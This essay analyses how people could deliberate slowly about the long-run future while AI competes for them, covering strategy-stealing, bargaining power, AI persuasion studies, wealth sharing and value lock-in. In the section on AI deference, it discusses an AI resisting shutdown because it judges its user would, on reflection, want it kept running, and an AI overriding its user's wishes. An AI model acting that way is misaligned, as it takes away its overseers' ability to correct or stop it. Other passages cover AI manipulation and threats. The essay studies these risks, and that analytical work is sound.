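Whether the loss happens only once depends on whether people's spending grows with their output. Suppose growth comes entirely from reinvested output. If the deliberators always spend a tenth of their output on themselves while their rivals reinvest everything, the deliberators grow a tenth more slowly, and dT reaches 1 after the rivals' economy has doubled about 14 times. That would take around 340 years at 3% growth, but only 14 years if the economy doubled every year. If the deliberators instead kept spending the same amount they spent at the start, they would permanently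 lose only a tenth relative to their rivals. A starting share of half would fall to 47% and stay there.

Food, housing and medicine for a stable population are much closer to a fixed cost. The cost of keeping people comfortable is therefore a weak reason to expect deliberators to lose, unless they want more as their income grows. Spending on safety may be harder to hold down, because the defenses a group needs depend on how strong its rivals are.

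Deliberators might also refuse profitable risks. Reckless groups will end up worse off on average if their gambles endanger only their own resources, but a group whose gamble endangers everyone keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss. Christiano doubts that this matters much for extinction, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident, though he says he could easily be wrong. The problem may be greater for smaller disasters, which would leave survivors to enjoy the gains.

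Keeping options open also puts deliberators at a disadvantage. A government that cares only about its own territory could promise to give up its claims to the rest of the solar system in exchange for chips today. Deliberators do not yet know whether they will want those claims, so they would have to refuse the bargain or offer something temporary. How much this would slow them down depends on how often other parties insist on permanent promises, and nobody appears to have estimated that.

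Scruples have a similar effect. A group that will not lie, exploit workers or create minds that suffer may fall behind one that will. Christiano thinks that such strong preferences probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to stop anyone unscrupulous. But he expects most human preferences to be compatible with defense and gathering resources.

### Goals that are easier to serve

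Some goals are easier than others to give to an AI or an institution. A fast actor can order its AI to maximize steel production by December and then measure the output. Deliberators want influence that they will later be glad to have, which is much harder to measure. Even if everyone's AI is aligned, the deliberators may need more time or better methods to check that theirs is doing well.

Institutions could drift in the same way. Christiano worries that large groups might be much more effective when they pursue measurable goals, and that society would then optimize for those goals whether or not anyone values them. He is less concerned about this than about misaligned AI, because he thinks institutions are weaker than the people in them. A large company mostly uses its influence to pay wages and dividends, and bureaucracies are not very good at defending themselves or acquiring resources.

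Simple goals also make cooperation easier. Two groups that can state exactly what they want can agree on a compromise and pool all their resources. Deliberators can't, because they don't yet know what they would be compromising over. If the fast actors formed one efficient coalition while the deliberators remained divided, copying the fast actors' investments would not be enough for the deliberators to keep up.

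Christiano suggests several remedies. Deliberators could divide the proceeds of a joint project now and negotiate about their use later. They could bargain over how the winner of a lottery would use the influence, then hold the lottery to concentrate it in one group. Or they could pool their resources and keep the power to block certain uses by vote. All work much better among people who trust each other and expect to have fairly similar values.

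Views that spread easily have a further advantage, since a rival who cannot defeat Alice's AI can still try to change Alice's mind.

The deliberators' values could also change because new generations replace the old. In Christiano's example, a 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them. Historically, this is the most obvious way people have failed to keep their influence. Christiano isn't very worried about it, because his own values came from many such generational changes and he is inclined to trust later generations in the same way. Such change could be acceptable in a long reflection if people reached it by reasoning, but not if it resulted from the pressures that decoupling is meant to keep out.

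### Threats and first strikes

Taylor's theorem assumes a prize of fixed size, but real rivals can shrink the prize by destroying things. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The majority cannot copy this strategy, because it would be threatening to destroy what it wants to keep. Christiano has no firm view of how serious the problem is but says it could be a big deal.

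Small groups can also exploit common projects. If everyone benefits from defenses against engineered pandemics, a group with 1% of the world's resources has little reason to help pay for them. The large groups will probably pay anyway, while the small one invests in growth.

Human bodies are another weakness. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten people with a plague or ruin the ecosystems they depend on, and they could not threaten it in the same way. Handing everything to machines cannot remove this vulnerability, because people need to survive to work out what they want. Christiano thinks storing people and reviving them later would be workable as an extreme measure, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary.

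The threat is closer to equal between slow and fast groups of humans, because both sides have bodies. A small group of fast actors would still have an advantage, because they could shelter themselves more easily than a deliberating population of millions.

The limits of matching are clearer in the case of a first strike. A reader of Christiano's post describes a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy but is shot before he can, because that strategy was to shoot first. Another reader replies that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy was available from the start, not that anyone should wait to copy one, so both gunfighters could have drawn early. The reply is correct about two equal opponents, but it does not help deliberators much, because shooting first is irreversible and they have chosen to do nothing irreversible until they have finished thinking.

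Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided that people then examine the ways it could fail. He adds that a large coalition can stop a dangerous minority, not just match it. After reading Christiano's list of ways the assumption could fail, one reviewer was persuaded that it is mostly false. For people who deliberate slowly, the assumption seems most reliable in investment and industry, where an AI can do the same work for any owner, and least reliable where a rival can gain from threats, surprise or permanent commitments.

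### Can an AI defer to its user and still keep up?

Delegation also requires an AI that leaves people in control while competing as well as any other AI. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argues that these aims conflict. People make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist who knew their true goals would avoid, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do much worse than one that plans freely toward the same goals. Some of the best strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand, so an AI that does only what its user understands could not use them.

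Dai compares the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is taking better positions but not know what to do about it. His only hope is to let his own AI choose every move, playing directly to win.

Christiano replies that an AI deferring to its user would follow an instruction closer to making money while keeping the user in control of any company it starts and the profits, or simply to acquiring flexible influence, than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The AI could pursue that with strategies its user would never have thought of.

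Dai objects that some of Christiano's earlier designs served much narrower wishes, such as scheduling a particular appointment. He suspects Christiano relies on narrow wishes when arguing that an AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it is competitive. Christiano answers that the narrow designs are only steps in training. He says the AI people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgment of which resources are useful would reflect everything unaligned systems know.

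He also explains that the AI should follow its user's preferences "on reflection", roughly what the user would want after thinking it through. The user of a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether they are still in control. Their wish to be in control can therefore guide the AI only if "control" means what they would recognize as control once they understood the situation.

Another commenter, riceissa, distinguishes six things that a "short-term" preference might mean, including how far ahead the preference looks and how much its holder has reflected. Christiano says he means the preferences about the near future that a user would have after reflection. Riceissa points out that people change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that acts on those preferences may displease the user now. Christiano expects this to be uncommon. He thinks an AI that understood people well enough to follow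 this debate should be right on average if it ever decided not to defer to the user.

Dai's follow-up is that an AI might resist when its user tries to shut it down, if it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that people may want the AI to defer in every case, as a safeguard against error, even when they would not prefer that on reflection. But this safeguard brings back some of Dai's problem, because the AI would sometimes have to follow a mistaken order.

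Christiano's argument is more convincing about ordinary resources. An owner doesn't need to understand chip design to want more chips, and an AI can judge which chips will be useful without knowing the owner's final view of ethics. His argument is less convincing when a strategy raises a moral question. If the fastest way to build factories involves creating millions of digital workers that might suffer, the AI has to predict what its owners would conclude about such minds, which is one of the questions they are still deliberating. The AI could wait for their answer and fall behind competitors, or act on its own prediction and partly replace the deliberation it was supposed to protect.

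### What decoupling needs

Deliberators need to keep their companies, land and computing power even when they aren't watching closely, without new laws or taxes eroding what they own. They also need secure political rights, because they could lose influence without losing any money. Christiano mentions a parliament with obscure rules, where skillful maneuvers favor one set of values. Secure rights would also protect people who deliberate badly, whom competition would otherwise weaken.

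People who deliberate while AI competes for them must still be able to defend what they own. If their share of resources had fallen from a half to 27%, their rivals would have 2.7 times as much. They would still be safe if an attacker needed three times the defender's strength to win, but not if it needed only twice as much. Defense-dominance, a condition in which holding resources is much easier than taking them, would therefore let people deliberate for longer at the same growth penalty. Nuclear weapons may provide something like it for the states that have them, if Fearon is right that deterrence would survive superintelligence, but they offer no such protection to a company, a city or a religious community.

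The AI systems must also protect their principals, the people they work for, without constant direction. An attack that unfolds in minutes leaves no time to deliberate, so the principals would have to say beforehand what the AI may do in their defense and which decisions it must leave to them. Orders that are too narrow may keep the AI from responding to a new kind of attack, while orders that are too broad could let it start a war that its principals would have refused to fight.

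Christiano does not seem to expect delegation alone to meet all these needs. In a discussion of his proposal, he guessed that many people would take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. He thought fast negotiations would come first and produce agreements that kept these people from suffering a huge competitive loss for moving slowly. He called this his single best guess but did not think it especially likely.

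An agreement to respect the holdings of those still deliberating would restrict the parties less than a pause would, since they could keep building and trading as fast as they liked. Fast actors might sign because they wanted the same protection from one another. An actor that already expected to overpower everyone else would have little reason to sign, so the deliberators would need to secure the agreement while the outcome of the race was still uncertain.

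## What do wealth and power gained in the race do to the deliberation?

A deliberating group can keep everything it owns and still lose influence over the outcome. People who disagree about the future have to bargain as well as reason, and the terms of a bargain depend on how well each side could manage without the other. A side with more money or better AI can also argue more often and more persuasively. Gains from the race can therefore change the outcome of the deliberation even if AI does all the competing.

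### How a lead changes a bargain

Imagine two parties, A and B, dividing 100 units of something both want, such as control over the resources of other star systems. If they can't agree, each gets a fallback, which is what it could secure alone. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that reasonable bargainers would choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If A receives x and the fallbacks are a and b, that product is

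(x − a)(100 − x − b)

It is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives A

x = 50 + (a − b)/2

If A and B are dividing 100 units and each could secure 10 without a deal (its fallback), splitting the gains from agreement equally gives each of them 50. If A uses AI early and raises its fallback to 60, the same rule gives A 75 and B 25, even though B's fallback is still 10 and nobody has offered a new argument.

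| A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share | What each gains by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 5 |

The split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks. If both parties race and raise their fallbacks to 45, they still divide evenly, but each now gains 5 by agreeing instead of 40, so a minor quarrel could end the talks. Lowering B's fallback helps A as much as raising A's own by the same amount, so each party also has an incentive to sabotage the other.

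The example keeps the total fixed, but a race might enlarge it. If early use of AI tripled the total to 300 while the fallbacks were 60 and 10, A would get 175 and B 125. B would have a smaller share but more than twice as much as under the original even split. That should please someone who mainly wants a comfortable life, but it is less help to someone who cares what fraction of the universe people use well.

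Wealth counts as a fallback only if it would survive a breakdown in talks. A company's market value depends on courts, customers and electricity, and its government can cut off all three. A state with its own chip factories and nuclear weapons would keep much more of what it had. A trillion dollars in shares therefore probably gives a shareholder less bargaining power than a trillion dollars' worth of data centers gives a government that controls them.

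### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The political philosopher John Rawls described people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Rivals at the start of a race are in a similar position. If A and B are equally likely to win, each has an even chance of ending up with 75 or 25. The average is 50, the same as each would get from an even split agreed today.

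A risk-averse party prefers the guaranteed 50. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, for instance, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 47. (Risk aversion would also shift the split in the later bargain, but only to about 76 to 24.) If the winner could take everything, the party would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 25, and the case for an early agreement would be far stronger.

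Overconfidence could prevent the agreement. With the same square-root preferences, a party that puts its chance of winning above about 57% would rather gamble than accept half. If both sides are that confident, no division satisfies both. When the winner takes everything, a party would refuse half only if it put its chance of winning above 71%, so higher stakes make overconfidence less likely to prevent a deal.

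Some actors may not be risk-averse. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill considers an AI that values money in strict proportion to the amount. It would want $500 trillion to give up a 50% chance of controlling a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. He was discussing deals with misaligned AI, but some human ideals have the same structure. A person who wants as many happy lives as possible, and thinks each one equally valuable, has little reason to accept fewer expected lives in exchange for less risk. Most people's aims are more modest, so the early agreement should appeal to them, though perhaps not to the most ambitious competitors.

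Christiano imagines Alice and Bob talking at a comfortable pace while the competition accelerates. One of them becomes vastly more powerful before they have agreed on anything, and by then it is too late for the promise of mutual respect that both would have preferred to make early on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion.

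Signing early does not ensure that the winner will keep the agreement. If A promised an even split and then won, it would get 50 by keeping its word and 60 by breaking it. A penalty of more than 10 would remove the temptation, but after the race B may be too weak to impose one. Ordinary contracts work because a court stronger than either party can enforce them. The great powers have no such court, and creating one would be hard once a single power was ahead.

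### Persuasion as both deliberation and competition

Christiano worries more about persuasion than about bargaining power. People need to talk to each other to reconcile their wishes, learn from others' experiences, and hear a view defended by someone who takes it seriously. But when one person, Alice, talks to another, Bob, she also has a motive to select her facts, mislead him and play on his fears. An outsider may be unable to tell whether she is manipulating him, and Alice may not be sure herself.

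Persuasion also gives both of them a reason to hurry. If Bob suspects that Alice will soon be able to manipulate him, he will want to become smarter first, or to rely on a powerful AI adviser before he has good grounds to trust it. He might have preferred to change slowly, but that would now make him easier to manipulate. In larger communities, groups can also exploit the rules of debate and compete for people's attention.

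Christiano doesn't think intent alignment addresses this problem, and he isn't sure a clean answer exists. If Alice wants to win Bob over, an AI that is aligned with her will help her do it. Bob's own AI can check her claims, but it then has to decide which arguments reach him. An AI can guard Bob's factories without involving him, but it can't protect him from persuasion the same way, because he has to stay open to other people's arguments to deliberate well.

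### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen laypeople to elite debaters, including four world champions. The elite debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

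| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

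The AI's advantage came from volume. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. A deliberating community could adopt a similar limit, but every citizen would still face an opponent as good as a champion debater, and one AI system can hold millions of conversations at the same time.

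Few listeners can check a dense page of claims in the middle of a conversation, so the side that can produce more claims has an advantage whether or not its case is better. Persuading people with more claims isn't obviously manipulation, though, because someone who changes their mind after hearing more relevant facts may be deliberating well.

AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with AI averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Packing a conversation with information changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions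 shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did. An actor could therefore use AI to mobilize its existing supporters without convincing anyone new.

These results may overstate how much persuasion could sway a long reflection. Researchers paid participants for their attention, signing a petition takes little effort, and the conversations concerned single causes, whereas a long reflection would concern basic values and last for years. Rival groups would also have their own persuaders, whose efforts might partly cancel out. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuasion at scale may be getting people to engage at all. Money helps with that, since a rich actor can buy advertising or own the assistant that people already consult every day.

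### Who has become rich so far

The AI industry has already produced very large fortunes. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, but it posted a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because of how it accounted for convertible notes. A private funding round six months before the offering had valued it at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX, which builds AI as well as rockets, went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. OpenAI reportedly raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

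Much of this wealth belongs to a few thousand people. Anthropic employees' stock awards were worth nearly $250 billion at the offering price (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

Some of the money has gone into politics. Super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One network of super PACs, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

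The spending achieved little. In a New York primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate race and lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The observers Sledge interviewed thought the donors had realized how unpopular AI was.

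So far, wealth from AI has not bought control of public debate, and the donors have partly spent against each other. But $79 million is about 0.005% of Anthropic's value at its offering. If the owners of that one company spent 1% of its value on politics, that would be $15 billion, about 190 times as much. The 2026 elections are weak evidence of what a campaign on that scale could do, especially with AI that is more persuasive than today's.

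Christiano expects people who can afford the most advertising, or whose views sound best in a shouting match, to resist limits on persuasion. They would lose out under such limits, and may use their advantage while they have it to block them. Wealth may also make the wealthy worse at deliberating. Wiblin extends MacAskill's worry about people with total power to those who merely become wealthy or influential, because they too meet less pushback.

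### What could protect the deliberation

People have proposed several remedies, which differ mainly in whose consent they need and in what would hold the winner to them.

| Remedy | Who has to consent | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal early agreement | Every party that might win | Law and reputation at first, then shared control of chips or AI |
| Negotiators who don't know who is winning | All sides, including whoever runs the competition | Isolation of the negotiators, and authority that nobody can revoke |
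| Division by predicted agreement | All sides beforehand | A predictor that the winner cannot alter |
| Separate deliberation | Each community | Control of communications, and defenses against outsiders |
| Pre-deployment agreement | States with leading AI projects | Inspection, joint control of hardware, and threats |
| Windfall sharing | Companies' directors and shareholders | Contract law, if the promise is binding |
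| Taxation | A legislature | Courts and tax authorities |
| Broad access to AI | Developers, or a government that compels them | Regulation, or copies that nobody can recall |

A minimal agreement is quicker to sign than a generous one and more likely to survive a lopsided race. Had A promised B only 35 units instead of 50, A would keep 65 after winning, which is more than the 60 it could get by walking away. A might still threaten to leave to try to get 75, but it would be bluffing. Christiano warns that a precise agreement reached in haste could take the parties far from the process they would have chosen, which is another reason to promise little at first. The early agreement could also forbid some kinds of manipulation, though the parties may disagree about how to define manipulation as much as about anything else.

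Christiano has other ideas for preserving ignorance, which he admits are pretty weird, such as having Alice and Bob isolate themselves from news of the competition until they reach a better agreement. A dozen delegates could perhaps live like this for years, but a nation could not. A government that learned it was winning would be tempted to replace its delegates, so the arrangement would work only if their authority were irrevocable. Few governments would grant that authority to people who were cut off from the news.

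The parties could instead promise that, long after the race, they will divide resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. This saves time because they only need to agree on a method. In a stranger version, Alice wins and simulates a Bob who won in her place. If she does it carefully, she can't tell whether she is the real winner or a simulation that Bob is running to decide how generous to be to her. The two can then negotiate without knowing which of them really won. Both schemes need technology far beyond today's, and in both the winner runs the computers. Bob would have to rely on Alice's honesty unless, before the race ended, the two had built the predictor together and placed it outside either's control.

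Communities could deal with persuasion more directly by deliberating separately. They could trade with each other but restrict the exchange of ideas, perhaps for a very long time. They would lose the chance to learn from one another, and their own richest members could still sway them. Reuniting would also be difficult, because either side might have turned hostile and might use the reunion to manipulate the other. Christiano suggests that they could share records of their time apart, or join new communities whose origins everyone trusts.

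The pre-deployment agreement is meant for rival states, in a scenario where one government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. That government could accept this, threaten sanctions or sabotage, or negotiate. An agreement would have two main clauses: no deployment until the AI is provably aligned, and a list of permitted uses and goals. The negotiation would be a "short reflection" between development and deployment, followed by the long reflection. Negotiators could easily agree to allow medical research and clean energy and to forbid promoting one narrow ideology. They would find it much harder to agree on fundamental physics, human enhancement and legal status for digital minds. Even preventing global catastrophes could be contentious, because it might require surveillance or weaken a nuclear deterrent.

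Governments could enforce it with inspections and shared control of hardware, as in the agreements to slow the race. A joint project like the physics laboratory CERN would let each side monitor the work from inside. The proposal leaves open whether these measures would make commitments credible enough. It also comes late, because two years before deployment the parties already know who is ahead, and the terms would favor the leader. The follower's main leverage would be its ability to damage the leader's project, which would leave the leader worse off without an agreement but could start a war. The proposal also suits a single launch better than a gradual release of stronger models, where no one moment is clearly "before deployment". It could still be useful if governments tied it to particular uses, such as AI control of weapons.

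### Sharing the gains

Another approach is to even out the fallbacks themselves. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that they could only come from an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. A company that doubts it will ever earn such profits gives up little by signing, so the clause relies on the same early uncertainty as a deal behind the veil. O'Keefe and colleagues do not present the clause as foolproof.

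In the bargaining example, where A's fallback is 60 and B's is 10, an even split requires A to transfer 25 units to B, or about 42% of A's fallback. Transferring 5% changes the split from 75–25 to 72–28, and transferring 20% makes it 63–37. These figures assume that B controls what it receives. If A instead gave the 5% to charities of its own choosing, B's share would rise by only 1.5 units, and choosing the charities would itself give A influence.

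Anthropic and OpenAI both began to outline ways of sharing their wealth with the public shortly before their planned stock offerings (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, which limits one way of turning the money into influence. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the public gains no say over the money until the fund pays it out.

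Anthropic's seven co-founders have made a larger personal pledge to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He also cites a rough estimate that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The company's filing calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, so nothing compels them to follow through. If they do, the gifts could greatly help people in extreme poverty, but the founders would still choose the causes.

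Governments can tax AI companies without their consent, and voters can remove the officials who control the money. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories earn monopoly windfalls. Taxes also mostly redistribute money within a country. A heavy American tax on AI companies would strengthen American citizens relative to the companies, but it would not help another country that had slowed down to deliberate unless the US government sent some of the money abroad. Voters' hostility to AI in 2026 suggests that such a tax could be popular at home, but a government would face no comparable pressure to share the money with its rivals.

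*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries, and spreading data centers among democracies. Broad access would reduce the advantage in persuasion, because everyone could consult an equally good adviser. It would do less to equalize bargaining power if people only rented the AI, because the owner could cut them off when talks broke down. A country with its own data centers and copies of the models would keep both if it refused a deal, so owning them would strengthen its position more than a subscription or donation of the same value.

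## Which questions would events settle before the reflection ends?

Equal bargaining power helps only with questions that are still open when the bargaining starts. A government may build today's view of justice into machines that enforce it before people reach a wiser one, and someone may launch ships to the nearest stars before people agree how to divide the stars.

### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a lock-in event as one that takes some feature of the world from notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run to a state where far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. Suppose ten forms of government each have a 10% chance of eventually prevailing. A war that raises one of them to 91% and cuts the others to 1% each is a lock-in event, even if the winning form takes centuries to spread.

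MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses this definition rather than the more obvious one, a state that nobody can escape. The obvious definition would exclude a society whose rulers could change it at any time but never want to, and MacAskill thinks such cases are among the most important. He accepts that his chosen definition has no sharp boundary, because uncertainty can fall by a little or a lot.

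A change is practically permanent if no one will ever both want to reverse it and be able to. The car-dependent suburbs that illustrate Hanson's argument would be expensive to reverse, but a later generation that hated them could pay to rebuild.

A successful long reflection would also end in lock-in, because Ord's sequence finishes with irreversible action. The danger is that events lock in an outcome before the reflection reaches an answer.

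### Values that outlast the people who chose them

One question for a reflection is how people should govern themselves and how easily they should be able to change the rules. A government with AGI could settle it in four steps, which MacAskill takes from *AGI and Lock-in*. First, it would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. Second, it would put the AGI in charge of the state, or build all military and police systems to obey the constitution. Third, it would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. Fourth, as the enforcing systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

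The original AGI would also have to rule on matters its makers never considered. If they wrote the constitution before anyone knew whether digital minds could suffer, the AGI would have to interpret a text that didn't mention such minds, and its interpretation could become permanent law.

Two countries could bind each other in a similar way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI would obey their treaty. Verifying this would require far better methods of working out an AI's goals from its weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that enforce an agreement. The bots could keep enforcing it indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

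When rivals in a race promise early on how the winner will behave, no court is strong enough to make the winner keep that promise. Treaty bots could enforce it, but the same technology would also let rivals make promises they could never correct. Christiano is inclined to favor "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. One simple restriction would be to give commitments an expiry date.

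Very long lives raise the separate question of how much control one generation should have over later ones. So far, death has limited that control. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could have lasted indefinitely.

Longer lives could unintentionally have a milder version of this effect. Ord's long reflection allows medical progress such as a treatment for aging, and patients would demand it. But the treatment would also slow the replacement of older generations by younger ones, which is one of the main ways societies have changed their minds. It would also give rulers a selfish reason to stay in office, because they would live to enjoy it. Term limits could provide some of the turnover that death does now, but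 the people with the power to introduce them would often lose office as a result.

A reflection would also ask what kinds of minds should exist and what they should care about. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose citizens were designed to be loyal would not need to watch them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, even a well-meaning generation in a free society could end it by giving all its successors its own moral views.

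Voting rights for digital minds could be just as hard to undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a rule of one vote per copy would give most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. They could then outvote anyone who wanted to change the rule.

People might also use technology to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable. MacAskill worries that ordinary people would face social pressure to do this too, for example by adopting an unshakeable abhorrence of views that their community condemns. Reflection is supposed to discover which convictions survive argument, but argument could no longer change these. One such person would matter little, but a ruling class that did this and lived for thousands of years could decide the long-run future.

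### Fewer rivals and fewer surprises

Entrenched rulers have often lost power because of foreign enemies, new inventions or their own mistakes. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could reduce all three risks. AI could forecast the results of a policy much better than today's advisers. Eventually, society might discover nearly everything there is to discover, after which no new invention could upset the existing order.

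Concentrated power would settle whose values count. A global dictator could still choose to reflect or to give up power, so the outcome is uncertain. MacAskill expects it to be worse than if the average person became dictator, because people who win contests for power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictatorship would also lose the gains that groups with different moral views can make by trading concessions. Even a well-intentioned world government would have no outside competitor pressing it to change.

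If no single power came to dominate, defense-dominance could preserve a balance among several. This would protect people who deliberate slowly, but they would keep only what they still had when conquest became impractical. A group that had fallen from half of the world's resources to a quarter could keep its quarter but would have little hope of regaining what it had lost. The reflection was meant to consider whether such a division was fair.

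A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, doubts that these mechanisms lead to stability. The reader suggests that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, leaving natural selection to shape the outcome. That could well happen if attacking remained worthwhile. But it wouldn't protect the reflection, because selection favors whatever wins, which may have little to do with what people would conclude after careful thought.

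### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need a perfect way to entrench itself at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The arithmetic resembles Ord's for existential security. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk stayed at 10% in every later period, they would eventually lose power, though if each period were twice as long as the last, they would have about a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk instead halved each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

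The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have passed it without knowing. Their liberal values have survived in recognizable form for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces, the values could last for an extremely long time.

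Leaders would have respectable reasons to take the early steps. In an intelligence explosion, they might face cheap biological weapons and highly persuasive new ideologies within a few years of each other. Widespread surveillance would help against both and would also help the leaders stay in office. MacAskill adds that giving up power can seem morally reckless, because someone worse might take it. Liberals and fascists in government would each have this worry about the other.

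An authority that governments created to protect a long reflection would face the same temptation. Its officials could sincerely believe that the world needed them for ten more years, and could believe the same thing when those ten years ended.

### Who gets the stars?

Ord's long reflection would postpone the settlement of other star systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that settlement could become possible soon after large-scale industry begins in space. The first ships would need to carry only enough information and machinery to start building on arrival, not people. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in about 14 seconds. At that speed, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade.

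The rule for allocating stars would decide much of what followed. If whoever reached a star first could keep it, the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when launches became possible. An auction would favor whoever was richest at that moment. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure could be based on a mistaken principle.

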